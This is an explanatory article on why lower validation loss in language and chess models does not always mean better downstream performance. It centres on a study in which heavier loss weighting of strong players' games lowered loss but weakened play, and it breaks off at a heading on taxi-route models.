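# When lower validation loss does not mean a better model: cases, causes and tests

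## What validation loss measures and why developers rely on it

Validation loss measures how well a machine learning model predicts data that its developers kept out of training. A lower loss means better predictions. It is the standard measure for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and researchers also use it for models of images, brain signals and chess games. Developers with several versions of a model usually keep the one with the lowest validation loss because they expect it to have the best downstream performance, which is how well it does what people want it for, such as winning games or solving problems. Loss and downstream performance usually improve together, but in one case a chess model's loss improved while its play got worse.

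### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

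Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 nats to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61, so confident mistakes add the most. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two always rank models identically on the same data. A loss of 0.69 nats is a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss at every token.

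Validation data must be new to the model. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for newcomers, warns that a model able to memorise long passages could approach a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value, on text it had already seen. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 150 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) for 100 passes over the same 75 million tokens. Its loss on held-out text fell to a minimum of 4.015 on the sixteenth pass, then kept rising as the model memorised its training text.

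### Terms from training and testing

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict a large body of data, such as billions of web pages, and the result is called a base model. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as ten thousand worked algebra solutions. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model using rewards for its own outputs instead of text to predict. For example, the model may write a program and earn a reward if the program passes its tests. For tasks like these, researchers often report pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. If a model solves 30 out of 100 problems within ten tries each, its pass@10 is 30%.

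Developers steer pretraining largely through the data mixture, the shares in which different sources enter the training data. A mixture might be 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They can get a similar effect through loss weighting, which multiplies the loss of some examples or tokens so that they count for more:

$$L_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a single token and w is that token's weight. With a weight of 3, each move by an expert chess player counts as much as three ordinary moves.

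State tracking means keeping a correct record of a changing situation from the sequence of events alone, as a blindfold chess player does. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for studying this skill because the true position is always known. A model that is given only lists of moves has to infer the position, the rules and some strategy to predict the next move well. Researchers can test what information the model holds about the position with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers it computes from the moves) to predict, for instance, whether a knight stands on f3.

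### Why developers trust loss

Validation loss is easy to measure because developers can use any text kept out of training, without writing questions or grading answers. In *Paloma*, a set of test texts from 546 domains, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers can refresh such a test by collecting more text, whereas new downstream tasks need expensive annotation.

Validation loss is also smoother than benchmark accuracy, because every token of a held-out text can shift the loss a little, while an answer to a benchmark question is either right or wrong. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) followed models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), especially for small models. Where the benchmark curves had a clear optimum, benchmark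 results and validation loss were both best at a batch size of about 64 sequences per update.

And loss falls predictably with scale. The usual formula, a scaling law, is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E a floor that no amount of scale removes. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted E = 1.35, A = 205, α = 0.283, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435 to models of 14 to 600 million parameters. With those values, a model of 600 million parameters should reach a loss of about 2.71 after 12 billion tokens, and about 2.53 after twice as many. They then extended the formula to repeated and paraphrased text, fitted it to their two smallest model sizes, and predicted the losses of models 2 to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%. That is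 good enough for planning a training run, but much too coarse for choosing between two models whose losses differ by 1%.

Developers have used the rule that lower loss means better downstream performance to select models, decide when to stop training and allocate resources, according to *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026). A proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss depends on the same rule.

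### Evidence that loss tracks ability

We can expect a model with lower loss to do better because, when the correct answer to a question is a single token, the model samples it with probability exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is its loss on that token. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, started from this identity and pretrained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese, models with equal pretraining loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On four of the harder sets, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These models all shared one corpus, one architecture and one tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into tokens), so the experiment could not show whether equal losses mean equal ability when the training data differ.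 Du and colleagues also noted that the loss on an answer is a different quantity from the average loss over a whole corpus.

In a newer and larger study, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, which they tested on 12 benchmarks. They fitted curves to predict benchmark accuracy from several measures that take little compute, including loss. Most of the fits had an R² above 0.95, meaning the curve accounted for over 95% of the variation in accuracy. But their training runs differed in computing power by more than a thousandfold, and almost anything that improves with scale will correlate with accuracy over such a range.

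Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy better directly from training compute than from loss. Their average relative error was 2.0% with the direct method, but over 6% when they predicted loss first and then accuracy from loss, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. Accuracy also depended on the data mixture, and models that they trained on general web text alone scored at chance on code and mathematics.

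In *InfoLaw*, a study from ByteDance, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much weight the mixture gave to high-quality text, and therefore how often that text was repeated. They calculated their "validation loss" from the benchmarks themselves. They report rank correlations between this loss and performance of −0.94 to −0.99 on five benchmarks, and −0.996 for the average. (At −1, the order by loss would match the order by accuracy exactly.) These correlations show only that two ways of scoring the same questions agree.

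Qin and colleagues provide a better test because they measured loss on general held-out text. Some of their models trained on the same documents many times and others trained on paraphrases, but average benchmark accuracy followed a single curve against validation loss. Mathematics and programming problems were too hard for models this small, so they measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy and again found a single curve. All the training text came from one corpus, so this is strong evidence that loss is a useful guide when the underlying data stay the same.

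Developers can sometimes use validation loss to identify models that beat a baseline, even when it doesn't rank those models in order of accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared their baseline with seven models trained on altered versions of the same text, for example with some input tokens replaced at random or with the order reversed. All seven had lower loss than the baseline and higher mean accuracy over five benchmarks, at 41.2% to 43.3% against 41.0%. But the model with the lowest loss (3.792) came second in accuracy, at 42.9%, and the most accurate model had only the fourth-lowest loss (3.870). The rank correlation between loss and accuracy works out at about −0.6 across all eight models and about −0.4 among the seven improved ones.

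Some of that disorder must be noise, since models of 150 million parameters score close to chance on several of these benchmarks. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports a similar case, in which two models of 130 million parameters differed by 0.017 in validation loss and had mean accuracies of 41.7% and 42.0%, with most differences on single tasks within noise. Validation loss is fairly reliable for separating good training methods from bad ones. It is much less useful for choosing between close competitors, and when the models are small, benchmarks may not be able to distinguish them either.

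### What an average leaves out

Noise is one reason a lower validation loss may not mean a better model. Another is that loss is an average over tokens, and the tokens that decide whether a model succeeds may be a small part of that average.

Suppose that a text has 100 tokens. Ninety-five are routine, and five depend on the state of something the text describes, such as the position of a chess piece. A developer changes the training method. The model gets slightly better at the routine tokens and much worse at the five:

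| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of 95 routine tokens (nats) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Loss on each of 5 state-dependent tokens (nats) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Mean loss over all 100 tokens (nats) | 0.955 | 0.905 |
| Perplexity | 2.60 | 2.47 |
| Chance of getting all five right | 61% | 0.7% |

The total loss on the routine tokens falls by 9.5 nats and the total loss on the other five rises by 4.5, so the mean loss falls. But the chance of getting all five right drops from exp(−0.5), about 61%, to exp(−5), about 0.7%. Anyone choosing by validation loss would therefore pick the second model, even if they needed the chess position and would find that model nearly useless.

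The numbers are invented, but real text is just as lopsided. Magnusson and colleagues added up a 7-billion-parameter model's loss separately for each string in its vocabulary, and found that the most common 5% of strings accounted for roughly half of the total. They contributed this much because they occurred so often, even though the model predicted them better on average than rare strings.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a Google DeepMind paper, that an error in a long text can have almost no effect on the average loss. Their proof concerns copying strings of 0s and 1s. For a wide class of models of the usual design, if a model copies some endless string correctly and with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero as they get longer. They also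 tested Google's Gemma 3 4B on strings of 0s, some of which ended in a single 1. As the strings grew, the losses on the two versions converged, while the model's chance of reproducing the final 1 collapsed.

Averaging is not the only difficulty, because loss also mixes correctness with confidence. For a yes-or-no task in which a model is right with frequency a and always gives its chosen answer the probability c, Veličković and colleagues write the loss as

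$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 is more accurate but has a higher loss, 0.70, because each of its rare mistakes adds so much to the loss.

Validation loss and benchmark accuracy can also diverge within a single training run. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes ordinary language models whose benchmark accuracy kept improving after their validation loss had started to rise. A multiple-choice question tests only whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the others, so a model can give every option a lower probability and still answer more questions correctly.

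### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When researchers call loss misleading, they may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a model with lower loss behaved worse, that models with equal loss behaved differently, or that the losses were not comparable.

Showing that lower loss went with worse behaviour requires two losses from the same data with the same weights, and a drop in performance too large to be noise. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) comes close to showing this. Between passes 29 and 49 over the training data, one brain-signal model's loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another model's performance declined on 16 of 23 tasks. However, the reported loss appears to be training loss, so memorisation could be the cause, and validation loss might have revealed the problem.

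*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) uses validation loss to compare models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Models with lower loss tended to reason better after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups, some models with lower loss reasoned worse than models with higher loss.

The same experiments include pairs of models with similar losses but different accuracy after fine-tuning. For these pairs, validation loss was not enough to predict the difference in accuracy, so the developer needs a second measurement. They are not evidence that lower loss does harm, because neither model had a clearly lower loss.

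Validation losses can be used to compare models only if they were measured under the same conditions. According to Magnusson and colleagues, the models must have the same vocabulary and be tested on the same text, fed to them in the same way, and none of that text can be in their training data. The choice of text alone can make a large difference. One of their models had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of scientific papers and 14 on another that overlapped with it, apparently because the first was full of typesetting code.

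Token weights can also change which model has the lower loss. If each of the five state-dependent tokens in the invented example counts three times, the loss is 0.877 before the change and 0.914 after it, which reverses the ranking. Any weight above about 2.1 has this effect. The earlier model also appears to have improved, from 0.955 to 0.877, although only the weighting has changed.

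## A chess model that improved its loss and played worse

Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, used weights of this kind to train chess models on human games, counting strong players' moves more heavily than weak players' moves. Their best model used a moderate weighting. It had a validation loss of 1.48 and reached a rating of 2570 on the website Lichess in bullet chess, where each player has only a minute or two for the whole game. A much steeper weighting lowered the loss to about 1.40, but the model played worse. Li and Jiang believe that this second model had learned to choose good moves but could no longer keep track of the pieces. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The two losses also may not be comparable.

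### Two skills from one list of moves

Li and Jiang's models receive the moves of a game but not the board position, and they choose each move without searching through possible replies. To play well, they need both state tracking, which is working out where the pieces stand, and decision quality, which is finding a good move in that position. A model that is good at choosing moves can still lose its queen if it tracks the queen's position incorrectly.

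Tracking the board depends on having the whole game. When Li and Jiang gave a 28-million-parameter model only the most recent moves, its rate of illegal moves rose from 1.06% to 2.60%. A larger model also tracks the board better. Linear probes recovered the board from model activations with 93.4% accuracy at 28 million parameters and 98.0% at 120 million. If those figures are shares of the 64 squares, the probes got about four squares wrong in an average position for the smaller model and just over one for the larger.

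According to Li and Jiang, learning to choose good moves and learning to track the pieces require different training games. Strong players' games show the model which moves are good, but they cover a narrower range of positions. Weak players make worse moves and reach more unusual positions, which gives the model more practice at tracking the pieces.

### Removing the weak players

Li and Jiang tried to make the 28-million-parameter model stronger by dropping weak players' games from its training data, but its rate of illegal moves rose from 1.06% to 1.82%. If such errors were independent, the original model would attempt at least one illegal move in 35% of games lasting 40 moves, and the filtered model in 52%. Loss on a validation set common to both models rose from 1.75 to 2.01. Part of that rise may have occurred because a model that has never seen weak players' games is worse at predicting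 their mistakes, rather than because it tracks the board less well.

Filtering doesn't always do harm. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a 210-million-parameter model only on games between players rated 1800 or higher, then continued training on games selected for players rated 2200 or higher. Its rating against the chess engine Stockfish rose from 1837 to 1890, and the 95% intervals (1817 to 1856 and 1870 to 1909) do not overlap. But the first stage used 1.07 billion games, so the model had plenty of practice at tracking the board before the narrower selection. During play, a chess program also kept track of the position and let the model choose only among legal moves, so some of the errors that Li and Jiang counted could not occur.

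### Weighting games instead of removing them

Li and Jiang wanted to emphasise good moves without losing the variety of the weaker games. They therefore kept all the games and weighted the loss, giving every move in a game a weight that depended on the game's rating. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is r. Li and Jiang compared three schemes and estimated how much of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the model's parameters, came from low-rated games under each:

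| Weighting | Ratio r | Share of gradient from low-rated games |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1:1 | about 70% |
| Linear | 20:1 | about 5% |
| Exponential | 200:1 | about 0.5% |

These shares must be rough. If low-rated games supply 70% of the gradient without weighting, a 20:1 ratio applied to the same games and the same model cannot push their share below about 10%, and a 200:1 ratio cannot push it below about 1.2%. The order of the schemes is still right. The exponential scheme is harsher than its ratio suggests because it also reduces the weight of mid-rated games. A game halfway up the rating scale gets about half of the top weight under the linear scheme and only 7% under the exponential one.

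Giving a game a tiny weight is almost the same as removing it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, showed this for one chess skill, escaping from check. About 7% of the positions in their training games were checks. They trained some models with a weight of 0.1 on every move made in check. For others, they kept 10% of those moves at full weight and dropped the rest from the loss. Either way, the odds that the model would answer a check legally fell to roughly a third of the odds with full training. The odds differed by only about 1% between the two methods.

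By that measure, the linear scheme is equivalent to dropping 95% of the lowest-rated players' moves from the loss, and the exponential scheme to dropping 99.5%. Li and Jiang similarly write that the steep weighting recreated the filtering problem. The equivalence also means that the linear scheme's advantage over filtering is a matter of degree. Badanin makes a different objection to weighting, that scaling the loss by rating "distorts the optimization", and would prefer to sample strong players' games more often. Marosi and Antal's comparison suggests that the choice between sampling and weighting matters little, at least for weights of around 0.1.

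Weighting the loss may matter less when a model trains on the same data many times. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weighting strongly affected image and text classifiers early in training, but the effect faded until most weight ratios up to 256:1 made no visible difference. Li and Jiang's models made only two passes over their games, so the weighting would still have had most of its effect.

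### Testing size and weighting together

To separate the effect of weighting from the effect of size, Li and Jiang trained all four combinations of two sizes and two schemes. They measured each model's illegal moves and its top-1 accuracy, the share of positions in which its most likely move was the one the human played:

| Model | Illegal moves | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 28M, uniform | 1.06% | 46.5% |
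| 28M, linear | 1.13% | 47.0% |
| 120M, uniform | 0.22% | 50.85% |
| 120M, linear | 0.26% | 51.2% |

They then played the models against each other. The last column below converts each score S into a difference in chess rating, using the standard formula 400 log₁₀(S/(1−S)):

| Winner and loser | Wins–losses–draws | Score | p-value | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28M linear beat 28M uniform | 40–23–37 | 58.5% | 0.043 | 60 |
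| 120M linear beat 120M uniform | 41–24–35 | 58.5% | 0.046 | 60 |
| 120M uniform beat 28M uniform | 80–54–66 | 56.5% | 0.030 | 45 |
| 120M linear beat 28M linear | 66–12–22 | 77.0% | below 0.001 | 210 |
| 120M linear beat 28M uniform | 66–8–26 | 79.0% | below 0.001 | 230 |

Moderate weighting almost certainly helped. Neither match that tested it is convincing alone, but together the two matches produced 81 wins and 47 losses, which would be very unlikely if weighting made no difference (p below 0.01). The size of the gain is much less certain. Badanin puts the 95% interval for a rating at about ±70 points after 100 games and ±50 after 200.

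Li and Jiang conclude that size mainly improves tracking, that weighting mainly improves decisions, and that the two together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. The matches support the last claim only when we compare models of different sizes. Greater size added 45 points without weighting and 210 with it, which suggests a strong interaction, but weighting added 60 points at both sizes, which suggests none. These results could not both be true if each model's strength were a single number. Adding the gain from the weakest model to the large unweighted model and the gain from there to the strongest gives 45 + 60 = 105 points, while the direct match between the weakest and strongest gives 230. Either the matches were noisier than usual or some of these models were particularly bad against certain opponents.

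The effects of size and weighting are also less distinct than Li and Jiang suggest. Increasing the size raised top-1 accuracy by more than four percentage points, while weighting raised it by half a point or less. If top-1 accuracy measures decision quality, size improved decisions far more than weighting did. Li and Jiang attribute most of the gain from size to better tracking, since a model that tracks the position accurately can predict the move more easily. They may be right, but then top-1 accuracy cannot separate tracking from decision quality.

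### The over-weighted model

Li and Jiang trained the exponential model at the larger size, 120 million parameters. It did better than the linear model on every measure they took without playing games. Its validation loss was 1.40 rather than 1.48, which means that the typical probability (geometric mean) it gave to the human's move was 24.7% rather than 22.8%. It made no illegal moves, compared with 0.26% for the linear model, and it predicted strong players' moves more accurately.

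Li and Jiang, however, describe the exponential model as the worst player of their 120-million-parameter models, with collapsed endgames. Users can ask these models to play at a chosen rating, but the exponential model stopped responding properly to that instruction. When the linear model played at 2600 against itself at 1200, the stronger setting won 27 to 13. For the exponential model the result was 17 to 16, no better than chance.

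The rating test doesn't establish that one model responded better than the other. If those figures are wins and losses, 27 to 13 is fairly good evidence that the linear model's control worked, and 17 to 16 is no evidence that the exponential model's did. But comparing the two records directly gives a p-value of about 0.2. Li and Jiang also give no score for the exponential model against the linear one, though they report full match results for the other four models, so readers can't calculate how much weaker the exponential model was or how likely the difference was to be chance.

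### Why too much weighting might hurt

Li and Jiang explain the result with a simple inequality. If P is playing strength, T is tracking and Q is decision quality, then

$$P \le \min(T, Q)$$

A model can be no better than the weaker of its two skills. Improving the stronger one does nothing, and improving it at the expense of the weaker one makes the model worse. Li and Jiang assume that heavier weighting reduces tracking and improves decisions, each in proportion to the logarithm of r:

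$$T(r) = T_0 - \alpha\ln r, \qquad Q(r) = Q_0 + \beta\ln r$$

T₀ and Q₀ are the levels without weighting, and α and β describe how quickly weighting changes them. If tracking starts out better than decision quality, strength is greatest where the two lines cross. Setting T(r) equal to Q(r) gives

$$r^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{T_0-Q_0}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

Suppose that tracking starts at 90 on some scale and decision quality at 60, with α = 6 and β = 4. The best ratio is then exp(30/10), or about 20:

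| Ratio r | Tracking T | Decision quality Q | Upper limit on strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 200 | 58 | 81 | 58 |

The model with the best decisions is now the weakest player, as in Li and Jiang's experiment. They expect larger models to start with better tracking and lose less of it to weighting. If T₀ were 96 and α were 5, the best ratio would rise to exp(36/9), or about 55.

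The invented numbers were chosen to fit the results. Li and Jiang have no common scale for T and Q, did not measure α or β, and tested only three ratios, which they acknowledge is too few to locate the best one. Many other curves that rise and then fall would match the results equally well.

The inequality explains one puzzling feature of the matches: extra size added only 45 points without weighting but 210 with it. Without weighting, decision quality would limit both sizes, so the larger model's better tracking should help little. With weighting, decisions improve and tracking becomes the limit for the small model, so extra size should help much more. But by the same logic, weighting should have helped the large model more than the small one, and it helped them equally.

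It is also unclear whether larger models tolerate heavier weighting. Weighting increased the rate of illegal moves by 0.07 percentage points in the small model and 0.04 in the large one, but the relative increase was about 7% in the small model and 18% in the large one. Marosi and Antal compared models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters and found that, at the same loss on other positions, removing 90% of the in-check moves set back the skill by almost the same amount at every size. The deficit also widened as models improved. Larger models improve more during training, so their deficit may end up larger.

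### Did the model lose track of the board?

Li and Jiang measure tracking mainly by the rate of illegal moves, and the exponential model made none. This is hard to reconcile with their diagnosis that exponential weighting recreated the filtering problem, because illegal moves increased when they removed weak players' games from the small model's training. Marosi and Antal also found more illegal moves when they withheld examples of check from training. One of their models, with 64 million parameters and no training on replies to check, gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check but would otherwise have been legal, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

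A model may still make legal moves with a faulty picture of the board, particularly in ordinary positions where many moves are legal. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, found tracking failures in games of random legal moves that were not apparent in human games. But Li and Jiang could have tested their explanation more directly with linear probes, which they used to compare the two small models and the large linear one, leaving out the exponential model. A drop from 98% in the exponential model's probe accuracy would have been good evidence for their explanation.

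Li and Jiang's analysis of late-game failures suggests how the model could do well on human games and badly in its own. In 63.2% of 1,000 games that a baseline model played against itself, they found a point after which severe blunders (errors costing the equivalent of five pawns or more) became much more frequent. In the linear model's games the figure was 19.5%, and the typical turning point came at move 31 instead of move 26. They argue that errors compound because a mistake leads to a position unlike those in the training games, where the model is more likely to make another. Validation loss can't detect this because every validation position comes from a game between humans, so the model's mistakes never affect the positions that follow.

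To estimate when a model runs out of familiar positions, Li and Jiang assume that the number of reachable positions multiplies by b with each move. With N training games, and a minimum of k games needed to support each position, the limit is

$$t^{*} = \frac{\log(N/k)}{\log b}$$

For example, 50 million games with k = 10 and b = 2 would provide enough support for about 22 moves. Doubling the number of games would add one move, while a tenfold cut in the number of useful games would remove about three. Li and Jiang treat this as a rough guide, since real positions multiply at different rates in openings, middlegames and endgames. The estimate makes late collapse after severe down-weighting more plausible. But they give figures on turning points only for the baseline and linear models, and for the exponential model they report just that its endgames collapsed.

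Endgame play could also collapse for a reason unrelated to tracking. Strong players often resign when they are clearly losing, so many of the games that are played out to checkmate come from weaker players. A model that learned little from those games might track every piece correctly and still be unable to win. In Li and Jiang's terms, that would be a failure of decision quality, even though it was caused by removing weak players' games, which are supposed to supply tracking.

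Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also found evidence, in *Transcendence*, that weak players' games teach good decisions. They trained chess models only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300. Both models reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always played the move to which they gave the highest probability. Different players make different mistakes, so the most popular move can be better than any one player's choice. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data. Diversity helped in their experiments, as Li and Jiang would expect, but it did so by improving the models' choice of moves.

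The experiment also changed several things at once. The exponential model had a ratio ten times as high as the linear model's, a different weighting curve and 100 million training games instead of 50 million. More games should normally help, so the extra data probably didn't cause the weaker play, but it could easily have contributed to the lower loss.

Marosi and Antal provide better evidence for the general mechanism because they changed only the examples of one skill. When they removed the same proportion of moves at random, the ability to escape from check developed at the normal rate. When they removed in-check moves, it lagged behind that of other models with the same loss on all other positions. In their formula, keeping a fraction f of the examples multiplies the odds of a legal reply by

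$$\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

where τ is the contribution of the rest of the training data. In their small models τ was about 0.0145 at a loss of 1.85. Take a position in which a fully trained model would give legal replies 99% of the probability, counting only legal replies and moves that leave the king in danger. With a weight of 0.05 on in-check moves, the formula gives 86%. With a weight of 0.005 it gives 66%. Yet the loss on the other 93% of positions would be identical.

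This shows that models with equal loss can differ greatly in a skill that their training neglected, but not that lowering the loss makes the skill worse. In Marosi and Antal's experiments, even models with no in-check training got better at escaping check as their general loss fell, though more slowly than fully trained models.

### The best checkpoint depends on how the model plays

Li and Jiang found another gap between loss and strength when they compared two checkpoints from the same training run. The result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely move. If the model gives move i a probability pᵢ, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

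$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

(This τ is unrelated to the one in Marosi and Antal's formula.) At a temperature of 1 the model plays according to its original probabilities, and as the temperature approaches zero it always plays the most likely move. Suppose it gives 60% to a good move, 30% to a reasonable one and 10% to a blunder. It would blunder in 10% of such positions at a temperature of 1, but in only 0.2% at 0.3. Over 40 such positions, the chance of at least one blunder would fall from 99% to 9%.

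| Temperature | Earlier checkpoint won | Later checkpoint won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 28 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 43 | 31 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 39 | 43 | 18 |

Li and Jiang suggest that the extra training mostly improved the probabilities of unlikely moves, which matter only when the model sometimes plays them. Validation loss is computed from the probabilities at a temperature of 1, so these improvements can lower it even though a model playing at a low temperature will almost never choose those moves.

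The evidence for a reversal is weak. The earlier checkpoint's lead at 0.1 is fairly convincing (p of about 0.02), but 43 wins to 39 at 0.3 is effectively a tie, and the difference between those two results is borderline (p of about 0.05). The tie at zero may contain almost no information. Badanin points out that two models that always play their most likely moves will repeat the same game unless someone varies the opening. If Li and Jiang started every game from the normal position, their 100 games were two games, one with each checkpoint playing White, each played 50 times. If the same colour won both, the score would be exactly 50 to 50 with no draws, as it was.

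### Which loss went down?

Even if the exponential model did play worse, its unweighted validation loss may not have been lower. Li and Jiang don't say plainly whether they applied the training weights when they calculated validation loss, but their description of the average as "dominated by high-weighted positions" suggests that they did.

Suppose that model U predicts strong and weak players about equally well, while model W is slightly better on strong players and terrible on weak ones. The validation set contains the same number of moves from each group:

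| | Model U | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on strong players' moves | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Loss on weak players' moves | 1.70 | 3.00 |
| Average, unweighted | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| Average, strong players weighted 200:1 | 1.50 | 1.41 |

W's loss is 0.09 lower than U's with 200:1 weights, but 0.60 higher without weights. W has the lower loss at any ratio above 13. If weak players made 70% of the moves, that threshold would be about 30, so U would have the lower loss under Li and Jiang's linear weights and W would have the lower loss under their exponential weights. If the reported loss was weighted 200:1, it would have barely reflected performance on the games that they believe the model had stopped learning from.

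Each loss may also have used its own model's weighting of the moves. In that case 1.48 and 1.40 are on different scales, and the weighting alone could explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it. If weak players supplied 70% of the moves, changing the ratio from 20:1 to 200:1 would reduce their share of the average from about 10% to about 1%. For that change alone to lower the loss by 0.08, the average loss on weak players' moves would have to be nearly 0.9 nats higher than on strong players' moves. Different validation games could account for some of the remainder, since each model appears to have had its own validation set.

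The choice of games affects these models' scores. The linear model's top-1 accuracy was 51.2% in the comparison of sizes and weightings, but 55.2% on 12,000 positions from games by players rated above 2100.

In the filtering experiment, by contrast, Li and Jiang used a common validation set, and the loss rose from 1.75 to 2.01, a clear warning. They could have tested the two weighted models in the same way, averaging the loss separately for strong and weak players. If the exponential model had a much higher loss on weak players' games, ordinary validation loss would have revealed the problem, and the weighting would have been misleading. If it had a lower loss on both groups and still played worse, the case against validation loss would be much stronger.

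Badanin fine-tuned the 1890-rated model on the games of individual players, including the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, and here the losses are comparable. On Nakamura's held-out games the loss fell from 3.039 to 2.862, the largest improvement among 14 such models, while the model's rating against Stockfish fell from 1890 to 1850. With 1,000 games and an interval of about ±19 points, that is probably a real decline, although it is the only clear one among the 14. But the model was meant to imitate Nakamura, and it matched about 57% of his moves in held-out games, up from 54%, so the lower loss did reflect better imitation. The fall in rating may also depend on the starting model, because Li and Jiang fine-tuned their linear model on 60,000 of Nakamura's games and estimate that it gained 50 to 100 rating points.

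## Legal moves without a reliable picture of the board

The over-weighted chess model made no illegal moves, yet Li and Jiang believe that it had lost track of the pieces. Both could be true, because neither a high rate of legal moves nor a low loss shows that a model tracks the board. Models of chess, Othello and taxi routes can follow the rules almost perfectly on ordinary test data, then fail when a game or journey departs from the usual pattern. Most of the experiments that found this compared models whose loss was already good. They show that a model with a low loss can still have gaps in its state tracking, but not that lowering the loss caused them.

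### When loss and tracking improve together

In early results, the model with lower perplexity also tracked the board better. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* compared models trained on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games. Some of the training games occasionally named the type of piece before a move, so the researchers could enter "N" after a sequence of moves and check whether the model responded with the square of a knight that could move. When they named the type of piece that moved next in the game, the model with the least data gave a correct square 91.3% of the time, and the model with the most data did so 100% of the time. When they named another type, the model with the most data was right 99.6% of the time. Perplexity per move fell from 15.9 with the least data to 7.4 with the most.

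Better information about the board also lowered the loss. With 15,000 training games, adding piece names to the training data cut perplexity from 23.6 to 15.9, although the test games didn't include them. But these models ranged from poorly trained to well trained, and loss may be a much worse guide to differences in board tracking among models that already predict well.

### Why legal moves prove little

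*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that encodes nothing about the board and still makes legal moves. Two players drop discs into seven columns, as in Connect 4, but each column holds 1,000 discs and play continues until every column is full. The model gives each column a probability of 1/7 on every turn. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so the model makes a legal move in more than 99% of board states.

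The problem barely affects the loss. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the model that doesn't count the discs has a loss of ln 7, or 1.946 nats. A model that counts them perfectly would have a loss of about 1.92, because counting helps only after the first column fills, in roughly the last 4% of the game.

Two positions can allow the same next moves and differ only in the moves they allow much later, so Vafa and colleagues test longer continuations. For their compression score, they take two sequences that lead to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. For their distinction scores, they take sequences that lead to different states and check whether the model allows the right continuations after each. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

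General-purpose language models can also choose legal moves without being able to describe the board. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the moves of human games and asked it to write out the position. They then sampled four legal moves in a row from GPT-4o's position and checked whether the same moves were legal in the real one. For the shortest games, cut off after five moves, they were legal about 60% of the time. For the longest, cut off after 50, they were legal about 1.5% of the time, though GPT-4o still had a nearly 100% chance of producing a legal next move. GPT-4o is now an old model. Harang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may track a position correctly and still make mistakes in writing it out.

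### Taxi routes through Manhattan

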